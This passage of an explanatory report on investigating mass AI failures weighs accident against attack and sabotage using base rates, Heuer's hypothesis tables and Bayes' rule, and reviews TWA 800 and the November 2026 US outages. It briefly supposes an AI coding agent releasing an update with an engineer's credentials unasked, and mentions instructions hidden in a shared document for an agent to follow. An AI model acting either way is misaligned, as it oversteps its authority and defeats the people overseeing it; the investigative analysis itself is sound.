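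An employee can use all this as cover. Someone who wants to destroy a database could give an agent a vague order and then blame it for going too far, or hide an instruction in a shared document and wait for a colleague's agent to read it. The second method would look like an outside attack in the agent's log, but the document's edit history might show that a member of staff added the text. Investigators would then have to apply the tests for intent to that person.

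## Weighing the four explanations against each other

By this stage investigators may have a timeline, a comparison of failed and working units, the results of a search for intruders and a record of who changed what. Sometimes one finding is almost enough to identify the cause. More often, several explanations each fit some of the evidence, and investigators have to weigh the findings together. Doing this by intuition is risky because people tend to give striking evidence too much weight and forget how rare some causes are.

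### How common each cause is

A base rate is how often a given cause has led to similar failures in the past. Nobody has compiled base rates for mass AI failures, so investigators have to borrow them from other industries, and telecom networks are a reasonable place to start. Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins (2025), in *Telecom Security Incidents 2024*, analysed 188 significant incidents that national authorities reported to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

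| Cause | Incidents | Share of incidents | Share of user hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | 113 | 60% | 31% |
| Human error | 35 | 19% | 23% |
| Natural phenomena | 25 | 13% | 35% |
| Malicious action | 15 | 8% | 11% |

User hours are the number of users affected multiplied by the hours of disruption. The last column may be the better guide because a mass failure is large by definition, but a few big events can change its figures sharply. Natural phenomena, mainly floods and wind, caused 35% of the lost user hours in 2024 but only 2% in 2023. The share of incidents with a malicious cause has been steadier, averaging 6% between 2012 and 2024.

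These figures transfer imperfectly to AI, partly because ENISA's categories don't match the four explanations. ENISA counts some power cuts as system failures, and 14 of the 35 human errors involved cut cables, but an AI investigator would treat both as natural common causes. Of the 15 malicious incidents, seven involved cut cables, three arson and three cable theft, so the 8% mostly reflects vandalism and theft. It also doesn't separate outsiders from insiders.

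A fleet of AI systems has fewer masts and cables that a storm could damage than a phone company does, and it depends more on software that reaches every unit at once. The telecom figures for faulty software changes may therefore be the most relevant. Such changes contributed to about one in seven incidents but about 30% of the lost hours, a larger share of hours than any other technical cause.

The share of incidents attributed to attacks differs in other industries. The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) classes 10% of 3,383 major incidents in EU finance as cybersecurity-related. In ENISA's data for all sectors, malicious causes accounted for 31% of incidents in 2024 and 48% in 2025, while the number of system failures fell from 753 to 447.

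Hacking probably didn't increase that much in a single year. *Incident Reporting* (2026), from Austria's computer emergency response team, CERT.at, criticises ENISA for presenting the jump without an explanation, and suspects that new EU reporting rules contributed to it. In Austria, voluntary reports have a much higher rate of malicious causes than mandatory ones, so a change in who reports can change the overall rate even if the number of attacks stays the same. ENISA's categories also seem to have changed, since 473 incidents in 2025 had an "unknown" cause and none did in earlier years.

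Base rates also leave out any attack that investigators mistook for a breakdown. They are still better than nothing, as long as investigators check how much the conclusion depends on them.

### Comparing the explanations in a table

Intelligence analysts often have to choose between explanations on incomplete evidence. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a collection of articles Heuer wrote for CIA analysts, includes a chapter on a method for doing this, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. Analysts first list every reasonable explanation, preferably with help from people of different backgrounds. They then list the evidence, including anything they would expect to see but don't, and make a table with a column for each explanation and a row for each piece of evidence. Working one row at a time, they judge how well that evidence fits each explanation.

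Reading across each row shows which evidence fits all four explanations. Heuer compares such evidence to a fever, from which a doctor can tell that a patient is ill but not which illness it is. The cars' minimal-risk stops in Wuhan are evidence of this kind.

Suppose hundreds of AI systems in one fleet fail together, and investigators make three findings. Every failed unit had just installed an update. The update had a valid digital signature, so somebody released it with the company's own key, but it had no change request. A search that would detect 70% of intrusions found none. A plus means a finding fits the explanation, and a minus means it fits badly.

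| Finding | Natural cause | Design flaw | External attack | Insider sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed units had just taken an update | − | + | + | + |
| Valid signature, no change request | − | − | + | + |
| Search found no intrusion | + | + | − | + |

Analysts next read down the columns and try to disprove each explanation. They give more weight to the minuses, because evidence that is merely consistent with an explanation is easy to find. The explanation with the fewest minuses is provisionally the most likely. In this case it is insider sabotage, which has no minuses.

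That ranking is hard to trust because no row in the table reflects how rare sabotage is, and a finding gets the same mark whether it fits an explanation slightly badly or is nearly impossible under it. Heuer warns that counting minuses gives only a rough ranking. He tells analysts to list their background assumptions as evidence, so base rates could have their own row. He also suggests replacing each mark with the probability of the finding if the explanation were true.

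*Making the Case for Abductive Reasoning* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, criticizes Heuer's work for offering psychological tips without mentioning errors of logic. This seems unfair to the table, since it is a point of logic that evidence fitting every explanation can't prove one of them. But Heuer's chapter leaves the analyst to combine the probabilities by judgment, even though a rule exists for combining them.

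### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule describes how much a piece of evidence should change the odds between two explanations:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under the other. In symbols, for explanations A and B and evidence E:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)]

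Suppose investigators initially think a design flaw is 20 times as likely as sabotage. They then find evidence that would turn up in 40% of sabotage cases but only 2% of cases involving a flaw. The likelihood ratio is 0.40 / 0.02 = 20 in favour of sabotage, which cancels the original odds and makes the two equally likely.

With four explanations, it's easier to multiply each one's prior probability by how likely the evidence would be if that explanation were true, then divide each result by the total so that they add up to 1.

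### A worked example

All the numbers for the imaginary fleet are invented, but they have reasons behind them. The starting probabilities are 0.30 for a natural cause, 0.60 for a design flaw, 0.07 for an external attack and 0.03 for insider sabotage. These probabilities are similar to the telecom shares of lost hours if system failures and human errors both count as design flaws. The split between attack and sabotage is a guess.

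If the cause was natural, the probability that every failed unit had just been updated is only 0.05, because an event such as a power cut would hit updated and older units alike. The probability is 0.60 for a design flaw, because updates introduce many flaws but others are present for years before they cause a failure. It is 0.20 for an attack, because most attackers would find another way in, and 0.60 for sabotage, because an update is the obvious method for someone whose job includes releasing them.

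Multiplying gives:

- Natural cause: 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015
- Design flaw: 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.360
- External attack: 0.07 × 0.20 = 0.014
- Insider sabotage: 0.03 × 0.60 = 0.018

The figures sum to 0.407. Dividing each by this total gives a probability of about 88% for a design flaw and about 4% for each of the other three explanations.

The next piece of evidence is the missing change request. If only 2% of the company's ordinary updates lack one, the likelihood of this evidence is 0.02 under both a natural cause and a design flaw. An intruder who had reached the release system might sign an update without filing a request, or might hide the change inside an approved update, so the likelihood under an attack is 0.30. A saboteur has similar options, and the likelihood under sabotage is 0.40.

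Finally, the search had a 30% chance of finding nothing if there was an intruder, and a 100% chance if there wasn't, assuming that it never raises false alarms.

| | Natural cause | Design flaw | External attack | Insider sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 30% | 60% | 7% | 3% |
| Likelihood of the update finding | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Probability afterwards | 4% | 88% | 3% | 4% |
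| Likelihood of the missing request | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Probability afterwards | 2% | 38% | 22% | 38% |
| Likelihood of a clean search | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Final probability | 2% | 45% | 8% | 45% |

The search found no intruder, which lowers the probability of an outside attack from 22% to 8%. Nearly all of the difference goes equally to a design flaw and sabotage, which each rise from 38% to 45%, so the result doesn't show that the failure was an accident. An insider with permission to release updates has no need to break in, so a search for break-ins can't rule out sabotage.

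If little evidence distinguishes two of the explanations, the operator needs more evidence. Heuer suggests that analysts consider merging explanations in that situation, but that would be a mistake here because the two call for very different responses.

### Evidence that would separate sabotage from a mistake

Since a saboteur and a careless engineer could have released the same file, the most useful evidence is again what the engineer knew beforehand. Investigators could look for a test in which the engineer ran the update and watched the units fail. They might expect to find one in 30% of sabotage cases but in only 3% of careless ones, because a careless engineer would have had to see the failure and then release the wrong version by accident.

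Searching for such a test is worthwhile because finding one would raise the probability of sabotage from 45% to about 89%. Finding none would lower it only to 37%, since most saboteurs wouldn't leave a record of a test either.

Investigators should look just as hard for an innocent reason for the missing request. An urgent message from a colleague asking the engineer to skip the paperwork would point towards a mistake, especially if it was sent before the failure and the colleague confirms it. So would evidence that the engineer habitually skipped requests for harmless updates. If the engineer had filed a request for every other update that year, the missing one would be more suspicious.

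### How much the numbers matter

The starting probabilities are the weakest part of the calculation, so investigators should repeat it with different ones. The next table uses the same three findings and likelihoods but changes the starting probabilities. Each cell gives the starting probability, then the final one.

| Starting assumption | Natural cause | Design flaw | External attack | Insider sabotage |
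|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 30% → 2% | 60% → 45% | 7% → 8% | 3% → 45% |
| Sabotage is rarer | 30% → 3% | 62% → 65% | 7% → 11% | 1% → 21% |
| Sabotage is more common | 30% → 1% | 53% → 20% | 7% → 4% | 10% → 75% |
| Attacks are more common | 30% → 2% | 47% → 34% | 20% → 22% | 3% → 43% |
| Nearly half of failures are malicious, as in ENISA's 2025 data | 17% → under 1% | 35% → 10% | 34% → 14% | 14% → 76% |
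| All four are equally likely | 25% → under 1% | 25% → 4% | 25% → 7% | 25% → 89% |

The probability of a natural cause never exceeds 3%, so investigators could set that explanation aside with some confidence. The probability of sabotage ranges from 21% to 89%, and any single figure would mostly reflect the starting assumption of the person giving it.

Together, the three findings multiply the odds of sabotage against a design flaw by 20 in every row, whatever the starting odds. Someone who began by thinking flaws were 100 times as common as sabotage should now think a flaw five times as likely, while someone who began by thinking flaws were five times as common should now think sabotage four times as likely. Investigators can therefore report this factor, the likelihood ratio, and let readers apply it to their own starting odds, as forensic scientists often do in court.

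That factor of 20 comes entirely from the missing change request. According to Heuer, analysts who use his method often find that their judgment depends on very few factors, which they should recheck. If 10% of ordinary updates lacked a request, instead of 2%, the probability of a design flaw would be 78% and that of sabotage 16%. The company can find the true percentage by going through last year's updates, which might take an afternoon and would help the investigation more than a long argument about how common saboteurs are.

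### Mistakes in combining evidence

Counting related evidence twice is probably the easiest mistake. Suppose somebody notices that the update had no reviewer's comments, and multiplies by 0.40 and 0.02 again. The probability of sabotage rises from 45% to about 85%. But at this company reviewers comment on change requests, so an update without a request will almost never have comments, whoever released it. Each new finding's likelihood should be its probability given the explanation *and everything already counted*. Here that is close to 1 under all four explanations, so the missing comments should not change their probabilities.

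The same error can affect base rates. The European Supervisory Authorities point out that many small banks share the same suppliers, so a single failure can produce dozens of incident reports. Counting each report as a separate failure would overestimate how often that cause occurs.

Another mistake is to treat a poor search that finds nothing as strong evidence against an attack. In the example, a search that could detect only 20% of intrusions would leave the probability of an attack at 19%, compared with 8% for the actual search and 1% for one that could detect 95%. A search of logs that the intruder had already erased might detect almost nothing, so finding nothing in them would leave the probability at about 22%. "We found no evidence of an attack" is hard to interpret without an estimate of how likely the search was to detect one.

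Investigators can estimate the search team's detection rate by staging intrusions on a copy of the system and counting how many the team finds. If it finds 14 out of 20, the best estimate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%, which would put the probability of an attack between about 3% and 13%. Real intruders may also hide better than hired ones, so 13% is the safer assumption. Repeating the same search on the same logs adds almost no evidence, because it will tend to miss the same things.

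Leaving out an explanation can distort the result without any sign of error, because the remaining probabilities still add up to 100%. If the investigators had never considered sabotage, they would have put the probability of a design flaw at 82% on the same evidence.

A complete list of explanations can still be too coarse. For example, one of the company's AI coding agents may have used an engineer's credentials to release the update without being asked. This is technically a kind of design flaw, but agents may skip change requests far more often than people do. Suppose investigators give it its own column, move 5 of the design flaw's 60 percentage points to it, and estimate that 40% of such releases lack a change request. The agent then becomes the leading explanation at 44%, and sabotage drops to 26%. A company that uses many such agents should probably include this column from the start.

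Heuer distinguishes an unproven explanation, for which there is no evidence, from a disproved one, which has evidence against it. Analysts should drop only the disproved ones. If they drop an explanation because they have no evidence for it yet, they won't look for any.

He is equally wary of analysts who settle on the first answer that seems good enough. An investigator who finds a real bug in the update may want to stop there, because the bug could have caused the failures. But someone could have planted the bug, or an attacker could have found and triggered it. The bug may also explain only some of the failures, as each of the three bugs behind Claude's poor answers in 2025 did. Investigators should check how many of the failures would have happened without it.

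The calculation above assumes that exactly one of the four explanations is true, but causes can combine. Naydenov and colleagues describe how a storm can bring down power lines, cut cables and leave a network running on batteries until they run out. If investigators suspect that an intruder exploited a flaw, they should add a column for that combination or, more simply, classify the failure by its trigger, the intrusion, and record the flaw as the weakness.

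The hardest problem is an attacker who imitates an accident. Suppose the update had come with a plausible change request. In the example, 98% of honest updates have one, but so do 60% of sabotaged updates. With the other evidence unchanged, the probability of sabotage would have been about 3%, the same as at the start, so a careful saboteur could avoid added suspicion by filing a plausible request.

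Investigators still shouldn't treat every ordinary failure as a clever attack. A perfect imitation would look the same as an accident, so the evidence can't favour either one, and the base rates still favour the accident. Heuer recommends noting how easily someone could have concealed or faked each piece of evidence. A change request is easy to fake, but the mobile network's record of when each unit lost contact is much harder to fake because another company holds it. Investigators should be equally cautious about evidence that points towards an attack, since some of it may be a false flag.

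### Standards of proof

How probable an explanation has to be depends on what people will do with it. An accident board tries to prevent the next accident. The NTSB, for example, determines a "probable cause" without defining "probable" as a fixed percentage, and American law bars its reports from civil suits for damages. Australia's transport safety bureau has been more precise, generally treating something as a contributing factor if the probability is above about two-thirds.

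A board investigating the imaginary fleet could probably already name the update as the cause of the failures. It would have to say that it hadn't determined why somebody released the update, just as the NTSB said it hadn't determined the reason for the pilot's actions on EgyptAir 990. That finding would be enough to justify requiring the release system to reject any update without a change request, which would help against careless engineers and some saboteurs.

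An intelligence judgement informs a decision that somebody has to make anyway, so it doesn't have to pass any particular threshold. American analysts use a standard scale on which "likely" means 55% to 80% and "almost certain" means 95% to 99%. They separately state their confidence in the sources and reasoning behind the estimate. In the example, they might report a roughly even chance of sabotage, with low confidence because many of the inputs are guesses. Even that could justify suspending the engineer's access for a week, which does little harm if the engineer is innocent.

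A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Courts generally refuse to put a number on this, but the 18th-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it was better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. At 45%, the case against the engineer falls far short of that threshold.

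The prosecution also has to prove that a particular person did it. Suppose better evidence raised the probability of sabotage to 95%, but five engineers could have used the account and all were equally likely to have done it. The probability that any one of them was guilty would be 19%. An accident board could still recommend that engineers stop sharing accounts, but no court should convict any of the five.

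Statistics can also mislead a jury. A prosecutor might argue that only 2% of honest updates lack a change request, so there is only a 2% chance that this one was honest. This is the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the probability of the evidence if the engineer is innocent with the probability that the engineer is innocent given the evidence. In the example, the probability that nobody meant any harm is 47%.

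## Deciding who investigates and what to announce

Several institutions may want to investigate a mass AI failure at once, including the police, a safety regulator, the operator and perhaps an intelligence agency. They apply different standards of proof and want different things from the same witnesses and machines, so somebody has to decide who leads. Somebody also has to make a public statement within hours, long before investigators can weigh the evidence properly.

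### Why police and safety investigators clash

A safety investigator wants the whole story, including the embarrassing parts, from the engineer who stopped a fleet of taxis by changing a 30-second limit to 3 seconds. Perhaps the engineer was on a double shift, the settings page made it easy to drop a digit, and two colleagues had nearly done the same thing. Those details could lead to safer settings pages at other companies. But a detective may take the same account as an admission of negligence or a saboteur's cover story, so a competent lawyer will probably advise the engineer to say nothing to either the investigator or the detective.

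Safety investigators and police also disagree about publicity. A safety investigator who finds a dangerous setting wants to warn other operators right away. The police may prefer to keep it secret, because a suspect who mentions an unpublished detail reveals inside knowledge.

Aviation has rules for this conflict. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, maintains them in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which covers air accident investigations. Under Annex 13, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, and investigators must keep it separate from any proceedings about blame. Cockpit recordings and witness statements stay confidential unless an authority decides that the benefit of releasing them outweighs the harm to future investigations.

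Annex 13 also has a rule for suspected attacks. If investigators learn or suspect that "unlawful interference" (such as hijacking or sabotage) played a part, the investigator in charge must immediately make sure that the aviation security authorities of the countries concerned know. The rule doesn't require investigators to stop work or hand over the case.

National law determines which agency leads the investigation. In the United States since 2000, the FBI takes priority over the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) if the attorney general, after consulting the head of the NTSB, decides that the circumstances reasonably indicate an intentional crime, though the NTSB can continue its own investigation. Diplomacy can also affect the choice. In November 1999, the NTSB was close to handing the investigation of the EgyptAir 990 crash to the FBI, but held off when Egypt objected.

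A similar rule for AI would need to define grounds for suspicion. Reasonable triggers would include a login that nobody can account for and code that neither the company nor its suppliers released. A match with a list of hackers' internet addresses would be a poor trigger, because innocent matches are common.

### TWA flight 800

TWA flight 800, a Boeing 747 bound for Paris, exploded off Long Island on the evening of 17 July 1996, 12 minutes after leaving New York, killing all 230 people on board. The crew had sent no distress call, the Atlanta Olympics were about to open, and many witnesses described a streak of light. A bomb or a missile seemed quite likely, and the FBI opened a criminal investigation alongside the NTSB's.

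The FBI and the NTSB pursued different explanations from early on. When divers had recovered only about a quarter of the aircraft, Lopez reported in Flight International that the FBI was trying to find out whether a bomb or missile had hit it, while the NTSB was examining a theory that vapour in the nearly empty centre fuel tank had ignited. This division of labour was sensible, but both agencies needed the same witnesses.

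The NTSB planned to interview witnesses itself. The FBI objected that interviewing a witness more than once could complicate a prosecution, and that the NTSB's investigation included outsiders. (The NTSB lets manufacturers and airlines take part because they know the equipment best.) The NTSB gave way, and FBI agents wrote summaries of what witnesses told them, without making verbatim records or asking the witnesses to check the summaries. The NTSB didn't get the witnesses' names until April 1998, and it judged that too much time had passed by then for new interviews to be worthwhile.

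In August 1996 the FBI's laboratory found traces of explosives on a few pieces of the TWA 800 wreckage, which looked like strong evidence of a bomb. The NTSB's *TWA 800 Overview* lists three possible innocent sources. The aircraft had carried troops during the Gulf War, it had apparently been used to train a bomb-sniffing dog, and the recovery operation could have contaminated the wreckage. Tests suggested that sea water would remove such traces within about two days. Most of the wreckage had been under water for longer, so the recovery operation was a plausible source. The NTSB never determined where the traces came from.

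The traces were misleading because investigators initially had no good estimate of how often such traces would be found on an airliner with no bomb on board. A bomb should also have left other signs. Investigators looked for these signs as more than 95% of the wreckage came ashore and they rebuilt much of the aircraft in a hangar. The NTSB found no large holes like those a missile would make, and no seats or bodies with the severe local damage that a bomb causes. Pieces of the centre fuel tank had come off the aircraft first.

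On 18 November 1997, 16 months after the crash, the FBI announced that it had found no evidence of a crime and suspended its investigation. The NTSB took nearly three more years. Its report, *In-flight Breakup Over the Atlantic Ocean* (2000), concluded that fuel vapour had exploded in the centre tank. The Board couldn't determine with certainty what had ignited the vapour, but it considered a short circuit outside the tank the most likely source.

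The Board's written findings were careful, calling it "very unlikely" that a missile fragment or a small explosive charge on the tank had ignited the vapour. At the public meeting, according to Aerospace Online (2000), the NTSB's head of aviation safety said that the physical evidence "indicates irrefutably" that no bomb or missile brought the aircraft down. This claim is broader than the written finding, and the evidence may well justify it, but people who distrust an agency will notice the change of tone. In 2013 several retired members of the investigation were still petitioning to reopen it.

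Because the two inquiries ran side by side, the NTSB could issue recommendations for making fuel tanks less likely to explode in December 1996, while the criminal investigation was still open. If it had waited for the FBI to finish, airlines would have received them 11 months later.

Investigators of an AI failure could avoid some of this friction, because two agencies can each hold an identical, hashed copy of a server log, whereas there was only one wreck. But the agencies would still have to agree on which of them interviews an engineer first, and whether the police can see what the engineer told the safety investigators.

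### Who could investigate an AI failure

No country appears to have a body that investigates AI failures in general. The NTSB can investigate a driverless car crash, as it did with Uber's, and the US road safety regulator can investigate a defect across a whole fleet. Neither would be an obvious choice if a thousand banking assistants sent money to the wrong accounts. The British and American government institutes that test AI models have relevant skills, but they mostly examine models before something goes wrong. In the EU, providers of high-risk AI systems will have to report serious incidents to national authorities, but that requirement doesn't by itself give the authorities a team ready to investigate.

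The UK has come closest for vehicles. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who investigate self-driving car incidents to prevent more of them, without assigning blame.

The nearest American model was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government set up in 2022 to review computer intrusions, partly in imitation of the NTSB. In 2024 the board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented an intrusion in which hackers stole American officials' emails. But it couldn't force anyone to give evidence, and some of its members worked for technology and security companies. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the board's members while they were reviewing a Chinese intrusion into American phone networks.

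People have proposed something similar for AI since at least 2016, when the American computer scientist Ben Shneiderman suggested a National Algorithms Safety Board. IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026) describes a more recent bill from Senator Mark Warner that calls for safety testing, security standards and the reporting of serious incidents. An investigation board could use those reports, but somebody would still have to investigate the incidents.

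The best argument for an independent body is that the operator usually holds the evidence and has an interest in the answer. Baidu has published no cause for the Wuhan stoppage, and only Anthropic could check its own account of Claude's poor answers. An independent body with the power to demand logs and weights could check such accounts. It could also find patterns that no single company sees, such as a fault in a shared base model, and it could promise witnesses some confidentiality more credibly than a company's lawyers can.

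There are serious objections to a dedicated board. AI is used for so many things that no one board could know them all, and an investigator of a failed medical assistant needs to understand medicine at least as well as language models. Mass failures have been rare, so the staff might spend most of their time waiting while their knowledge of AI models went out of date. The board would also depend on the developer's own engineers to explain the system. The NTSB has the same problem with aircraft makers, but it's worse when one of the engineers may be the saboteur. And a board that collected model weights from several companies would attract thieves.

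Aviation boards also have records that AI lacks. Every airliner carries recorders that use a standard format, and the manufacturer's design is on file. An AI board without comparable records would probably have to write "not determined" in many of its reports.

These objections are stronger against a large new agency than against a small permanent team inside an existing accident board. Such a team could borrow specialists from medicine or finance when needed, and examine model weights on the developer's premises instead of storing them. It would still need the legal power to demand evidence, which the Cyber Safety Review Board lacked.

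### The outages of November 2026

In November 2026, American officials had to explain a series of failures publicly while investigations were still under way. Within about a week, outages hit Microsoft's email and office services, air traffic control, several large banks and an internal network at the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic spy agency. These were general computing failures, not failures of AI models, but people immediately asked whether somebody had attacked the country.

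The most disruptive was the nationwide halt to flight departures on Friday 13 November. Hanson (2026) reports in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that instability spread across 17 of the 22 centres that control aircraft between airports, and that traffic didn't resume until 8:15 pm. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the system, counted about 12,462 cancelled flights but cautioned that the halt didn't directly cause all of them. The network was receiving roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. It stabilised after L3Harris, the contractor that runs it, blocked a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas.

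A flood of traffic can be an attack, so suspicion was reasonable. On the Friday night the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said it "doesn't appear" that a cyberattack was involved but added that nothing was certain, according to *Transportation secretary still doesn't totally rule out that a cyberattack may have* (Ma, 2026). *What caused the FAA ground stop?* (Boggs, 2026) reported on Saturday morning that a router had failed during routine maintenance. By that day the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, was blaming either the faulty router or an error by the contractor, L3Harris, which had been installing a new router in El Dorado as part of a move from copper wire to fibre.

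On Sunday Duffy told interviewers that the intelligence agencies had seen none of the "footprints" they associate with a cyberattack, but that the government didn't know the root cause and would publish anything the FBI found. That mix of confidence and caution is close to right for an early statement. His answer on sabotage was weaker. According to Ma, Duffy said officials didn't think anyone had sabotaged the installation, and called the technician a "good American patriot". Patriotism is poor evidence either way, and the commands the technician entered and the work order for the job would be much better.

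Mullin then told Fox News that AI might be behind the outages, because programs that rewrite code to fix themselves could set off a chain of other changes. *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages* (Edwards, 2026) attributes the suggestion to a technology expert. *Homeland Security Head Says Huge Outages Are Linked to AI* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Mullin describing his source as "one guy in the tech industry", whom he didn't name. The claim contradicted Duffy's and fed existing speculation about an AI tool for routing aircraft, which the FAA had introduced days earlier. Representative Ted Lieu replied, "How about we get some facts before just saying stuff?"

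On 18 November Mullin told a House committee that he was "98 percent confident" that adversaries hadn't hacked the systems. Christopher Raia, the FBI's deputy director, testified that the bureau's cyber teams had been involved "from day one" and had found no sign of malicious activity. He wanted to keep working until the government was "120 percent sure" (Matishak, 2026, *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*).

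Mullin's figure of 98% is hard to interpret because he didn't explain how he arrived at it, and it isn't clear whether it applied to each outage or to all of them. If it applied separately to four unrelated outages, the chance that none was an attack would be 0.98⁴, or about 92%. The figure also covered only hacking by adversaries. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, similarly ruled out "an orchestrated attack by a foreign malign actor", which doesn't exclude a criminal gang or an employee with a grudge. Raia's statement was broader, and it is more persuasive because his teams were involved early enough to search before repairs wiped the evidence. But the FBI hasn't described what it searched, so outsiders can't judge how likely the search was to find an intruder.

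Officials and experts meanwhile suggested that the whole series of failures came from companies and agencies rushing to patch old systems as AI tools found security flaws faster than ever. Warner made this argument on 17 November and called it preliminary. Clayton told the committee that the rate of patching was increasing. Kitson (2026), in *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages*, reports that almost all of the failures were traced to maintenance or bugs, and quotes experts who blame old, overcomplicated systems and the rush to protect them.

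Maintenance has good evidence behind it. The evidence for hurried patching is much thinner, as a comparison of the individual outages shows:

- The router in El Dorado was part of a long-running replacement of copper wire, not an emergency security fix.
- In Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, the company attributed its outage to a hidden Windows defect in the servers that handle email traffic. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, other traffic had moved to the same servers, and North American demand was at its peak. Microsoft said the three together would normally have been harmless.
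- Chase blamed a technical bug and said cybercrime wasn't the cause, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Wait, Why Did Every Major Bank Just Go Down?*.
- The NSA said its service had deteriorated during scheduled routine maintenance, and didn't mention AI.

IANS points out that neither the NSA nor the FAA had established AI-driven security updates as a shared cause. The theory could still be right about the general pressure on these systems. Investigators could test it by counting each organisation's emergency patches that month and checking whether the last change before each failure was one of them.

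More is now known about the ground stop, and the parties disagree about who is to blame. On 30 November L3Harris said that two types of router were incompatible, and that moving a circuit from copper to fibre had made the problem worse. It asked the manufacturer for new software. The manufacturer had already said that its router worked as the installer had configured it. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, testified on 1 December that a contractor had accidentally triggered the ground stop while trying to solve a network problem (Chappell, 2026, *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*).

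The next day Duffy told a Senate subcommittee that L3Harris had misconfigured the El Dorado router, which created a loop of data, and had monitored the network poorly. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports that his department then asked its inspector general to investigate the company, including for possible misrepresentations about testing. L3Harris welcomed the investigation and disputed Duffy's claim that it hadn't supplied test logs.

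A configuration error is the most convincing of these explanations, though "incompatible routers" and "wrong configuration" may describe the same fault from two points of view. It also has a precedent in an FAA outage in 2009. Hanson notes that the department's inspector general traced that outage to a router misconfigured by a technician from Harris, one of the companies that later formed L3Harris.

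It is still unclear why the Amarillo router began flooding the network at the same time as the one in El Dorado, since L3Harris had finished its work in Amarillo weeks earlier. An attacker sending both routers the same command would produce this pattern. It would also occur without an intruder if a message from the El Dorado router set off the same fault in the similarly configured Amarillo router. The routers' logs might show which explanation is right. Both routers went to an L3Harris laboratory in Florida, with FAA staff present and the FBI offering support. That may be the best place to find people who understand the routers, but it put the main physical evidence on the premises of the company under suspicion.

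Even a true explanation may not reassure anyone. Rahmanan (2026), in *The FAA's explanation is more terrifying than a cover-up*, remarks that a sophisticated attack would at least suggest that stopping American aviation takes expertise. Officials who have changed their story twice will have trouble persuading people that the cause was so ordinary.

### What a wrong announcement costs

Some organisations have to say very early whether they suspect malice. Under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, organisations in sectors such as energy, banking, health and cloud computing must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. In it they must state, where applicable, whether they suspect unlawful or malicious acts. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report, including the likely root cause, about a month after that.

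Twenty-four hours is very little time, since even the Illinois water pump story took nearly two weeks to reject. The answer can also depend on which records a company checks first. In the imaginary fleet example, the missing change request raised the combined probability of an attack or sabotage from about 8% to 60%. A company that didn't check the change records until the second day would have given the authorities a different answer on the first day.

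NIS2 makes an honest mistake less risky for the organisation reporting an incident. The organisation has to say only whether it suspects malice, not prove it, and the mere act of notifying doesn't increase its liability. The early warning also goes to the authorities, not the press. Problems are more likely when a tentative "yes, we suspect malice" leaks and the press reports it as a finding.

**Insurance.** In June 2017 malware called NotPetya spread from Ukraine around the world and disabled tens of thousands of computers at the American drug company Merck, which claimed about $1.4 billion from its property insurers. Several refused to pay, saying the policies excluded hostile or warlike action by a government. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military in February 2018. A New Jersey court still ruled for Merck in December 2021, finding that the exclusion was meant for conventional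 warfare, and an appeals court agreed in 2023. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024.

Insurers have since rewritten their exclusions. Lloyd's of London now requires standalone cyber policies to exclude state attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function, and to set out how the insurer and the customer will agree on who was responsible. Some standard clauses give most weight to the conclusion of the victim's government. A minister who blames a foreign state in a television interview could therefore help an insurer reject a large number of claims, and withdrawing the accusation a month later might not undo the damage. Because insurers have an incentive to call the event a state attack and policyholders have one to call it a crime or a glitch, investigators should give little weight to either side's description.

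In February 1998 intruders broke into American military computers while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq. Some of the traffic came through the Middle East, and officials suspected Iraq. The FBI traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had been advising them. The United States had not retaliated by then, but striking Iraq over the intrusions before they were traced could have been a disaster.

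An older case, the explosion of the American battleship Maine, turned out worse. The ship blew up in Havana harbour in February 1898, killing more than 260 sailors. A US naval court blamed a mine, a Spanish inquiry blamed an explosion inside the ship, and the two countries were at war by the end of April. In 1976 a study led by an American admiral, Hyman Rickover, found that an internal explosion was more likely, probably from a fire in a coal bunker. Historians still disagree about the cause, and the court's finding wasn't the only reason for the war.

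Under international law, a state may take countermeasures only against the state responsible for a wrongful act, and it acts at its own risk if it misidentifies that state.

If investigators announce too early that the failure was an accident, people stop looking for an intruder, as they did at the Saudi refinery. If they say nothing, anonymous accounts online supply the explanation, as happened in Wuhan.

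### A first statement

The safest early statement separates what investigators know, what they have excluded and what they haven't yet tested. For an imaginary fleet of driverless taxis, the operator might publish this on the morning after the failure:

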